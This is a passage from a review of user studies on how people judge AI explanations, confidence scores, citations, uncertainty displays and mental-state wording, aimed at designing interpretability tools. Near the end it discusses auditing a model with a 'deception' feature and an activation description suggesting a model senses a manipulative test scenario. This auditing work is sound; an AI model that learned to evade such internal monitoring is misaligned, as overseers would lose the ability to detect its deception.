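| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text makes people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are right. Their figures don't support this for the full text, since people who saw it accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion better. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The apparent advantage of showing both sides falls within that range, so it is promising but needs a larger study.

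### Confidence, trust and mistakes

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of an agent's decisions and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

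A short video of the agent in a similar situation led to 53.0% correct answers. A sentence describing the agent's next action led to only 28.7%. People also rated their confidence in each answer:

| Confidence | Video: correct (number of answers) | Next action: correct (number of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 55.6% (9) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 28.6% (42) |
| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 28.7% (129) |
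| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 29.7% (172) |
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 20.8% (48) |

With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, except for five answers at the bottom of the confidence scale. With the sentence, Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but that pattern depends on the nine least confident answers and the 48 most confident ones. Accuracy stayed at about 29% between those extremes. A safer reading is that confidence was unrelated to accuracy with the sentence. People were still confident or very confident in 55% of the answers they gave with it.

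Participants also rated their understanding of the two kinds of explanation about equally, at 3.56 out of 5 for the video and 3.50 for the sentence. A forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps had the lowest rating for understanding but the second-highest accuracy (34.9%). A designer who chose among these displays using users' ratings of their own understanding would have preferred the sentence to the forecast.

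Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 participants a picture of a social situation with a model's moral verdict and its step-by-step reasoning, which they had either left intact or given one planted error. Asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, people said yes for 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. Since 15.5% also reported an error in sound reasoning, even the 39% figure overstates how many noticed the missing step.

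Missing steps hardly affected agreement with the verdict, which fell from 4.21 to 4.00 out of 7. Trust fell from 3.23 to 2.86, a smaller drop than for the other errors. Across participants, trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82. Park and colleagues infer that people judge the reasoning by whether they like the conclusion. That is plausible, but everyone answered the questions in the same order, and the correlation could also arise if noticing an error lowered both ratings. The result on missing steps is the most worrying for interpretability displays, because labels and pruned graphs mislead mostly by leaving things out, and people noticed omissions less than the other errors.

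Explanations don't always distort confidence. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict incomes or students' results with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which may explain why accuracy didn't improve. The relation between confidence and accuracy was about the same across groups. Participants learned after each choice whether they had been right, which may have kept them from becoming overconfident. People reading a feature page usually don't get this feedback.

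### Possible causes of unearned confidence

One possible reason is that people take an explanation that is easy to read as a sign that it is sound. In Park and colleagues' experiment, phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered the odds of someone reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. This estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so some of the reduction may be fewer false alarms. Palod and colleagues found that when people called a reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they called the text unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Clear text may have made people less critical, or they may have called a text helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

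Other results count against a simple version of this idea. In Marusich and colleagues' study, extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and in the hiring experiment, longer reasoning was no more effective than brief reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six layouts of GPT-5's reasoning on 50 participants. Slightly more people preferred a version with an explicit plan (26%) than plain step-by-step text (22%). But when the text contained a planted error, people identified the step containing it 96% of the time in the plain version and 57% of the time in the version with a plan. The plain version was the easiest to check, and participants also rated it the easiest to understand.

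In the illusion of explanatory depth, people feel they understand how something works until they try to explain it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, and the ratings fell after people wrote out how the devices worked. Chromik and colleagues found a similar drop in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), which tested people without technical training on charts of how much each input contributed to a prediction. The data scientists described earlier, who felt they understood such charts but missed most of the planted problems, may have had the same illusion. A tool could use this effect by asking users to make a prediction before it asks whether they understand.

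Irrelevant technical detail may also make an explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with added neuroscience that explained nothing. The neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to experts. There is less evidence that pictures of brains make an argument more credible. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), Michael, Newman and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect. Bennett and McLaughlin's review, *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy* (2024), combined 60 experiments and found a small overall effect. It was stronger for text than for pictures, and stronger for people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than for how convincing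 they found the explanation.

If the same holds for neural networks, words such as "layer 18" and "activation" may affect readers more than a diagram does. This is a problem for designers because the details that let a researcher trace a finding could merely make it look scientific to a product user. An experiment could test this by showing people the same claim with and without an irrelevant layer number.

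An explanation might even raise trust without containing any information. In a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, experimenters asked people to let them go first at a photocopier. Adding the empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked nearly as well as a real reason when the favour was small, but did not help when it was large. Eiband and colleagues tested such placebo explanations in a food recommendation system in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Trust was similar with empty and real explanations, but the experiment had only 30 participants in three groups and could easily have missed a difference.

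Palod and colleagues' one-sided arguments were close to placebos as explanations of how the AI had reached its answer. People said the arguments helped them understand this in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning text, but a different model had written the arguments afterwards, from the finished answer. They could contain good reasons for the answer, but they were not a record of how the first model had produced it.

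The remaining possible cause is that checking an explanation takes effort, and people may skip it when agreeing is easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures that forced people to think, such as making them wait before they could see the AI's explanation. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice. In the hiring experiment, participants had to decide for themselves first and could not click a decision button for five seconds, yet visible reasoning still increased agreement. Avoiding effort therefore can't easily explain the whole effect.

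None of these experiments used SAE features, attribution graphs or descriptions of activations to test a cause of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The survey of data scientists comes closest to a placebo test, because people who saw charts with shuffled input names were no less confident that they understood the charts. The persona-chart studies had no such comparison. The PatchLens results fit several of the causes but don't test any of them.

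### When explanations make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze, which crossed a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

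The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. Following a highlighted line until it hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size alone. Overreliance also fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and fell when a correct answer paid more. The researchers suggest that many earlier studies found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

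Their reasoning can be put as a rough inequality. Checking is worth the effort when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and c is the effort of checking. In the maze, d is close to 1 because every wrong path visibly crosses a wall. Few explanations of real systems have this property. A wrong arrow in an attribution graph looks the same as a right one.

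Easy access to evidence can also prevent harm, though explanations may make people less inclined to use it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about factual claims. Everyone could open two source documents with a click. Adding a written explanation did not reliably change people's use of the verdicts, their confidence or their trust in the system. They accepted 36% of wrong verdicts without an explanation and 39% or 32% with one, depending on its type. But 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. The reduced checking did no measurable harm here, but it might if the explanation were wrong in a way that only an unopened document could reveal.

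Reading the strongest passages on a feature page takes little effort, but d can be close to zero, as with the "coffee" feature that also responds to coffins. Testing a well-chosen sentence takes slightly more effort and has a much higher d. An easy check reduces overreliance only if its result would be different when the label is wrong.

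## Experiments on showing uncertainty, quality scores and sources

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether readers are better at judging a finding about a model's internals when they are shown how uncertain it is. The evidence comes from other displays, including image descriptions, machine translations, search answers and weather forecasts.

### Quality scores for explanations of images

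*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge a model's answers about images they can't see, as when a blind person asks a phone app about a photograph. In an online experiment, participants read a question about an image, along with the answer and explanation from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Without seeing the image, they judged whether the answer was right.

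Some of them also saw a quality score for the explanation. One score, visual fidelity, measures whether the explanation describes the image correctly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turns the explanation into yes/no questions about visual details, then looks at the image and answers them:

visual fidelity = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

The other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. The software hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation. A separate model then estimates, for each possible answer, the probability that the remaining text implies it:

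contrastiveness = P(text implies the chosen answer) / sum of P(text implies each possible answer)

In one example, the model said a photo showed noon when the right answer was afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock but not the time on it. Half of the visual details were correct, so fidelity was 0.50. The text implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" with 0.72, which gave a contrastiveness of 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, a useful warning about an explanation that reads well.

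Each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgements per set of questions. On common-sense questions, people who saw the product of the two scores were right 11.1 percentage points more often than people who saw only the explanation, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. Showing either score alone reduced belief in wrong answers by only 2 to 4 points. A group shown random numbers did worse than the groups shown real scores, so the benefit didn't come only from seeing a number.

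These figures leave out every judgement that a participant marked "unsure". If low scores led people to mark the hardest cases "unsure", the remaining judgements would look more accurate even if nobody had become better at judging. The scores also gave participants information they couldn't otherwise get, because GPT-4o had seen the image. A label score on a feature page likewise gives information to a reader who hasn't read the test passages.

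Participants paid little attention to the name of the score. Their accuracy was nearly identical whether He and colleagues presented the same numbers as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or simply the AI's confidence. A careful name such as "fuzzing score" may therefore do little to stop readers from treating a score of 85 as an 85% chance that a label is correct.

Replacing the fidelity number with a list of the visual details that GPT-4o had and hadn't confirmed improved judgements, but replacing the contrastiveness number with a list of other answers the explanation might support made them worse. A list of false details is perhaps easier to act on than a list of alternatives.

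He and colleagues also showed four kinds of score under the same description and found that people judged more accurately when the score was better calibrated. Calibration error accounted for about 60% of the variation in accuracy, though this figure is imprecise because it rests on only four kinds of score. Calibrating a score requires an answer key, which can contain errors. On questions from blind users, GPT-4o's wrong answers had slightly higher scores on average than its right ones, which the researchers attribute mainly to a key that marked valid answers as wrong. Feature labels have no answer key, so a tool's maker can't easily find out whether labels scored 85 are right more often than labels scored 70.

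### Feedback on a translation the reader can't read

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four kinds of feedback on 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. They read English health advice about COVID-19 with a Spanish machine translation and decided whether it was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to check it. Half of the 20 translations were good enough to share. Participants decided once without help and again with one kind of feedback:

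- Error highlights marked suspect words in the Spanish text.
- A written assessment by a language model described the translation's quality.
- A back-translation turned the Spanish back into English.
- A question table listed questions about the English text, with answers from the original and from the back-translation side by side.

| Feedback | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
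|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 3.83 |
| Written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.39 |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.39 |

Every kind of feedback except the highlights reliably improved on people's first decisions. The written assessment misled people most often, yet they found it as helpful as the question table.

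The table's lead is probably smaller than it looks. On a measure that adds points for confident right answers and subtracts them for confident wrong ones, the table group scored 0.488 with feedback and the highlights group 0.239. But the table group already led by 0.282 to 0.156 before anyone saw feedback, which accounts for about half of the final gap.

The highlights were at a disadvantage because they marked errors in a language the participants couldn't read. Many interpretability displays have the same problem. For example, an error node in an attribution graph shows that something is missing but not what. The back-translation and the question table instead let people compare two English texts and draw their own conclusion. A feature page could offer a similar comparison by listing passages where the label predicts activity beside passages where the feature is active. In most groups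 in the translation experiment, people were still better at recognising good translations than bad ones, so such a comparison wouldn't catch every wrong label.

### When a source becomes a badge of authority

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults, using answers from Google's AI search summaries. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid or invented links had as large an effect as valid ones. The effect was statistically reliable on only three of the nine topics, including inflation and jobs, so it may depend on the subject.

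Colouring the text by how certain the AI was lowered trust instead. Trust fell more when the display marked only low-certainty passages than when it marked high-certainty passages too. Li and Aral measured trust, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether people became better at telling good answers from bad ones. It does suggest that companies have a commercial reason to show links and leave out uncertainty if they want users to trust their products.

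Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random links, taken from other people's questions, less than answers with relevant links. It isn't clear how they noticed the difference, because they hovered over a citation to see its web address for only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%). Those who hovered tended to trust the answer less, but they may have done so because they already had doubts.

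Votes in public comparisons of chatbots also give mixed evidence on whether people favour answers with accurate citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people choose between two search-based answers, irrelevant citations increased an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). A language model judged which citations were relevant in about 800 conversations. But in *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, people preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. People with research questions may be more used to checking references, but none of these analyses tests that explanation.

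Links to real sources can help people judge an AI's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with three links to real, relevant pages. When answers had no explanation, the links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. Adding an explanation undid much of this benefit, as people who saw both agreed with 77% of the wrong answers.

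When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links also raised people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some of that confidence was justified, because more people had found the right answer, but about two-thirds still accepted the wrong one. Participants clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of cases.

Stating an answer's weakness outright reaches people who don't click for details. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people which of two answers they trusted more, then asked again after adding true notes about each one. The weaker answer might be labelled as having "no traceable origin" or as covering only one aspect of the topic. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 of 300 with them. Although the notes came close to telling people which answer to choose, people still didn't choose the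 better one in almost half of the comparisons. Some participants said that sources didn't matter for questions of opinion. The sample was also narrow, since only six of the 21 participants completed every task, and those six made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

Chatbots often mention evidence without linking to it. In the real conversations analysed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 31.9% of the relevant answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. The software that detected references to authority was right only about two-thirds of the time, so the true ratio of answers with such references to answers with a web address is probably closer to 16 to 1 than to the 24 to 1 these figures suggest.

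Provenance on an interpretability display can work like these citations, since a product user who can't check a line such as "layer 7, 24,576 features" may assume experts have approved the result. Every provenance field should therefore link to something the user can inspect, such as the passages behind a label. Because most people won't click, the display should also show the result of any check next to the claim. "This label failed on 20 of 100 test passages" helps someone who never opens the passages, and "Nobody has tested this label" is better than an empty field.

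### Error bars, dots, animations and words

Suppose patching one direction raises the probability of a refusal by an average of 10 percentage points over 400 prompts, with a standard deviation of 5 points. These numbers are invented, but the effects of single edges in GPT-2 Small varied about this much relative to their average. A 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 9.5 to 10.5 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the effect on one new prompt could easily be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. The table shows ways to present this result and how a reader might misunderstand each one.

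| Format | What the reader sees | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Error bar | A bar from 9.5 to 10.5 | "The next prompt will change by about 10 points." |
| Quantile dot plot | 20 dots from about 0 to 20, each standing for 5% of prompts | "The researchers tested 20 prompts." |
| Animated sample outcomes | One possible effect after another: 12, 4, 9, 15 | "The effect is whatever the last few frames showed." |
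| Verbal hedge | "Patching probably raises refusals" | "Probably" can mean 55% to one reader and 95% to another. |
| Plain frequency | "More than 5 points on 84 of 100 prompts" | "There is an 84% chance that the explanation is right." |

Error bars are familiar and compact, but people often misread them. The review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) reports that readers can give too much weight to the range inside the bar, or mistake the bar for a set of values. It also describes an experiment in which confidence intervals for an average misled people more than intervals for single outcomes. In the patching example, the bar from 0 to 20 would therefore be safer to show someone who wants to know what to expect from the next prompt.

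Readers may also treat the end of a bar as a boundary between safe and unsafe. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people deciding whether to cut off electricity in high winds were more cautious when the forecast had a 95% interval rather than a 50% one. They seem to have checked only whether the interval crossed the danger line. Someone reading a probe's score could make the same mistake by checking only whether its bar overlaps the null baseline.

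*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) explains that dots are easier to turn into probabilities because people can count them, whereas the width of a bar doesn't directly show a probability. If 3 of 20 dots are below a line, the chance of a result below it is about 15%. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several experiments in which people drew better conclusions from quantile dot plots than from intervals. Animations also let viewers see how often each outcome occurs. According to the 2020 review, they helped people compare two or three uncertain quantities more accurately than error bars did.

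The best format for estimating a quantity may not be the best for making a decision. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared intervals, animations, smooth curves and quantile dot plots in a game about fantasy sports. Players saw the points their team might score with and without a new player. They estimated how many times out of 100 the new player would improve the score, then decided whether to pay for the player. Dot plots gave the least biased estimates, but other formats led to better decisions. Smooth curves without a marked average led to unbiased decisions when the spread of possible scores was small, but every format led to substantially biased decisions when the spread was large.

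Most players said they judged by the distance between the two distributions, regardless of their spread. Marking the averages made this slightly worse and usually led to poorer decisions. Feature pages and probe results usually show the average most prominently, so they may encourage the same shortcut.

Kale and colleagues asked for answers as "times out of 100" because earlier research suggests that people reason better with frequencies than with probabilities, but their experiment didn't compare the two wordings. The evidence for stating frequencies in words therefore comes from that earlier research and from the success of dot plots, which show frequencies as pictures. Frequencies in words also fit in a caption.

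Verbal hedges take up even less space, but they seem to prompt little checking. In the chat records behind *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, the ratio of users who asked for evidence to users who carried on was only about 10% higher after hedged answers than after unhedged ones. This is a correlation, and the records don't show whether anyone checked elsewhere.

Showing uncertainty can still help. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), information about an AI's uncertainty improved people's decisions. But a format that works for forecasts may not work for a feature page, where readers may not know what quantity the bar measures.

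### Why one percentage hides two kinds of doubt

A page might claim that a feature tracks deception. For this to be true, the feature has to be more active on deceptive text in general, not just in the sample. The deception also has to be what makes the difference, rather than something that often accompanies it, such as words about crime. Roughly,

P(claim is true) = P(difference is real) × P(deception explains it, if it is real)

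This might be 0.7 × 1 with a small sample and no plausible rival explanation, or 1 × 0.7 with a huge sample and a good rival explanation. (These numbers are also invented.) Both pages would show "70% confident", so the reader couldn't tell from the percentage what work remains. More passages of the same kind could settle the first case but would leave the second at 70%. Settling the second would require honest text about crime and deceptive text about other subjects.

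The second probability is also much harder to estimate. A tool could use a language model to generate an overall confidence figure, but this would make a guess about meaning look as precise as a measured sampling error.

An alternative is to show the two separately. Fygenson and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 923 people in total. Participants saw a wind-speed forecast with an interval and, in some cases, a statement that the forecasters' confidence in it was low, medium or high. They then decided whether to switch off an electrical circuit to prevent a fire. The statement changed their decisions, and several visual versions using colour, transparency or blur had similar effects.

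The experiments show that people take both kinds of uncertainty into account, but not that doing so improves their decisions. Participants' bonuses depended on outcomes that followed the statistical forecast alone, so the forecasters' confidence did not help predict them. Confidence labels on a feature page could influence readers just as much, which is a reason to assign them by a clear rule.

For the deception feature, the page could show an interval for the difference in activity and, on a separate line, "Confidence in the meaning: low. Words about crime would explain the result equally well." The reason matters more than the word "low" because readers can use it to decide what to test. Text is also safer than blur, since blurring the edges of an interval makes it harder to see where it ends.

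### Making people think before they see the explanation

Designers can also control when people see an explanation. Cognitive forcing makes people commit to their own answer, wait, or make a request before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the AI's explanation alone. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort, benefited more on average.

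Forcing people to think can also make them reject good advice. Committing to an answer first might add to this problem if people are then reluctant to change their minds. The translation experiment by Ki and colleagues fits that pattern, because participants stuck with a wrong first decision more often than they abandoned a right one. But every participant decided first, so there is no comparison group to show whether doing so made them more reluctant.

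In an interpretability tool, a 30-second wait before each label in a graph with 50 nodes would add up to 25 minutes, and a researcher would soon look for a way to turn it off. The extra effort is easier to justify for an auditor who is about to pass a model based on a few labels. The tool could ask the auditor to predict whether a feature will be active on a new sentence, then show the result. This takes more work than reading the label, but it gives the auditor immediate feedback on whether the label is reliable. A casual product user would probably skip this step, and the 2021 results suggest that the people least inclined to make the effort would also gain the least from being forced to.

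## Mental-state wording: studies of its effect and arguments about when it is justified

A reader who sees a feature labelled "fear" may conclude that the model is afraid, and an error bar showing how precisely the tool measured the feature won't prevent that. People attribute mental states on very little evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

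### Why people attribute minds

Psychologists call this habit anthropomorphism. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, use three factors to explain when people do it:

- *Elicited agent knowledge.* People know far more about human minds than about other systems, so they reason from what they know. Someone who has never heard of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) still knows what fear is.
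- *Effectance motivation.* People want to understand and predict the things around them. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, strengthened this motivation in five studies, for example by making a nonhuman agent seem less predictable, and people then saw it as more human. An auditor who is trying to explain a model's strange behaviour is in a similar position.
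- *Sociality motivation.* People want company. This probably matters more for users of a companion chatbot than for readers of a feature page.

The theory predicts when people will see a mind in something, but not whether they are right. Seeing a mind has consequences either way. According to *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010), it affects whether the thing can influence people, whether they hold it accountable and whether they think it deserves moral care.

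An interface can encourage people to anthropomorphise a model. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists cues such as first-person pronouns, "I think", "I feel", names, voices and avatars. It cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein in which human-like cues had a small positive effect on people's social responses to chatbots, including trust and rapport.

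Interpretability tools have their own cues. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) sometimes describes an activation in the first person, as in "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A separate model wrote that sentence, but it reads like the inner voice of the model under study. Emotion names on features and comparisons with the brain are also cues. When Anthropic introduced NLAs to the public, it compared activations to neural activity and said that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". There is less evidence about brain icons. One study found that a chatbot met people's expectations better when it showed a brain icon together with statements such as "I believe that the user stated...", but that result doesn't show whether the icon contributed.

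### A chatbot that appears to think

Many chatbots display a "thinking" message while the user waits. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how such messages affect people's impressions. They had 234 people describe two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling, and the chatbot answered each with a short suggestion. Before the suggestion, some participants saw a five-second animated panel with a statement about emotional support, such as aiming to validate their feelings. Others saw a panel with a promise of expert guidance, and the rest saw no panel.

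GPT-4o wrote the suggestions from the same instructions in every group. It wrote the "thinking" in response to a separate prompt for a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions, so the "thinking" did not record how the model arrived at its suggestion.

| Average rating | Emotional text | Expert text | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
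| Overall empathy (0 to 100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with no text, the emotional text reliably raised ratings of responsiveness, empathy and warmth, and the expert text reliably raised understanding and trust. The groups did not differ reliably in how competent or respectful they found the chatbot, or in whether they wanted to talk to it again.

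Part of the effect comes from participants reading the text accurately. The responsiveness questions were about whether the chatbot expressed emotions and considered the person's mental state, and the emotional text promised something close to that. But some participants also took the panel as evidence of how the chatbot produced its response. One gained confidence because the chatbot "was really processing before responding", although the panel stayed up for five seconds regardless of what the model was doing. Another took the text as confirmation that the advice came from reliable sources, when it had only promised this. Some people were also disappointed when an ordinary suggestion followed these promises.

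The experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the five-second pause, because people who saw no text also had no pause. A panel that read "Preparing a reply" during the same pause would have separated them. Participants also answered questions about whether chatbots have feelings and intelligence, and the groups' answers did not differ reliably. Cox and colleagues treat this as a check that the groups were comparable. But the questions came after the conversations, so the result also suggests that a display can make a chatbot seem warmer without convincing people that chatbots have feelings.

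### Mental and neutral wording compared

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. One version included the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 who instead read articles about the dangers of AI.

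The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and so can provide evidence that there is no meaningful effect. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no difference between the wordings, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven outcomes favoured no difference, one gave weak evidence of an effect and five were inconclusive. Reading mental language about language models didn't lead people to use more of it in their own writing. The articles about dangers did change people's answers to a repeated question about AI's effect on society, so a single reading session can shift opinions.

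Inie and colleagues (2024) had found a similar result in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, a study of 954 people that used descriptions of fictitious products. Mental-state wording did not increase trust overall, and the type of product seemed to matter more.

These results count against the idea that a few mental verbs quickly distort public opinion. They are less informative about interpretability displays, because Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and society, but not about whether an AI thinks, believes or feels. A reader could take "the model believes" literally and still give the same answer about who is to blame for a chatbot's mistake.

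Studies that change more than the wording do find effects on how people see the system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) used videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion framing changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (2025) reports that human-like design made people anthropomorphise the AI more, while its effects on trust differed around the world. The measures of trust included a game in which people could send the AI points worth real money and hope to get some back.

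A designer with limited time should therefore probably address first-person text and companion-like presentation before individual verbs. The main reason to choose verbs carefully is accuracy, since a caption can be wrong even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of AI.

### What activity in a "fear" feature shows

Neuroscientists call the mistake of reading a mental state from brain activity alone "reverse inference". When researchers show people frightening faces and find that the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, becomes active, they are making a forward inference. The inference is reversed if they see an active amygdala and conclude that the person is afraid. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on brain imaging, explains that this fails because learning, surprise and attention also activate the amygdala.

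How badly it fails depends on how selective the region is and how common the state is. By Bayes' rule,

P(fear | active) = P(active | fear) × P(fear) / P(active)

The same calculation applies to a feature. Suppose a feature labelled "fear" is active on 90% of passages about fear and 5% of other passages, and 2% of all passages are about fear (these numbers are invented). Passages about fear that activate the feature then make up 1.8% of all passages, and other passages that activate it make up 4.9%, so only about 27% of the passages that activate it are about fear. A test with equal numbers of passages about fear and about other things would hide this, because the feature would match its label on 90% of the first group and 95% of the second.

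Some neuroscientists concluded from this problem that every reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging study, rejects that as too pessimistic, because a pattern that occurs only with one state is good evidence of that state. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)* (2019), which compares language models with brain recordings, requires either that earlier work has established what the region does in a similar task or that the same experiment links the region's activity to the process in question.

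Interpretability researchers can check selectivity more easily than neuroscientists can, since they can measure a feature's activation on millions of passages. But perfect selectivity would only show that the feature tracks fear, not whose fear it is. The fear could be a character's or the user's, or the feature could represent the idea of fear without attributing it to anyone.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's public post about the work, an emotion's vector is active on depictions of characters who display that emotion, and the "loving" vector is also active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply to a user who writes that everything is terrible. Steering with such vectors changes the model's preferences, so the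 evidence is causal as well as correlational. It supports a caption such as "Adding this direction changed which options the model preferred". It doesn't support "Claude felt love", because a model needs some representation of what loving replies are like to write one, whether or not it feels love.

"Emotion concept" is a careful term, but readers can easily drop the word "concept". A summary by the Luo Lab at Stanford concludes that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" can be useful for language models. The experiments may well justify monitoring the emotion concept vectors, but "psychiatric" suggests that the model has a mind that can be treated.

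### What a "deception" label could mean

The Gemma 2 feature described earlier has labels such as "Dishonesty, deception, or misrepresentation". An auditor who sees it activate while the model answers a question needs to know which of several things it tracks. The table gives cases that would help distinguish them.

| What the feature might track | Should be active on | Should be inactive on |
|---|---|---|
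| Text about deception | An accurate encyclopedia article on fraud | A misleading sales pitch with no words about lying |
| Recognition of someone's deception | "This car has never been in an accident", from a seller who has read a repair record that shows one | The same sentence from a seller who has never seen the record |
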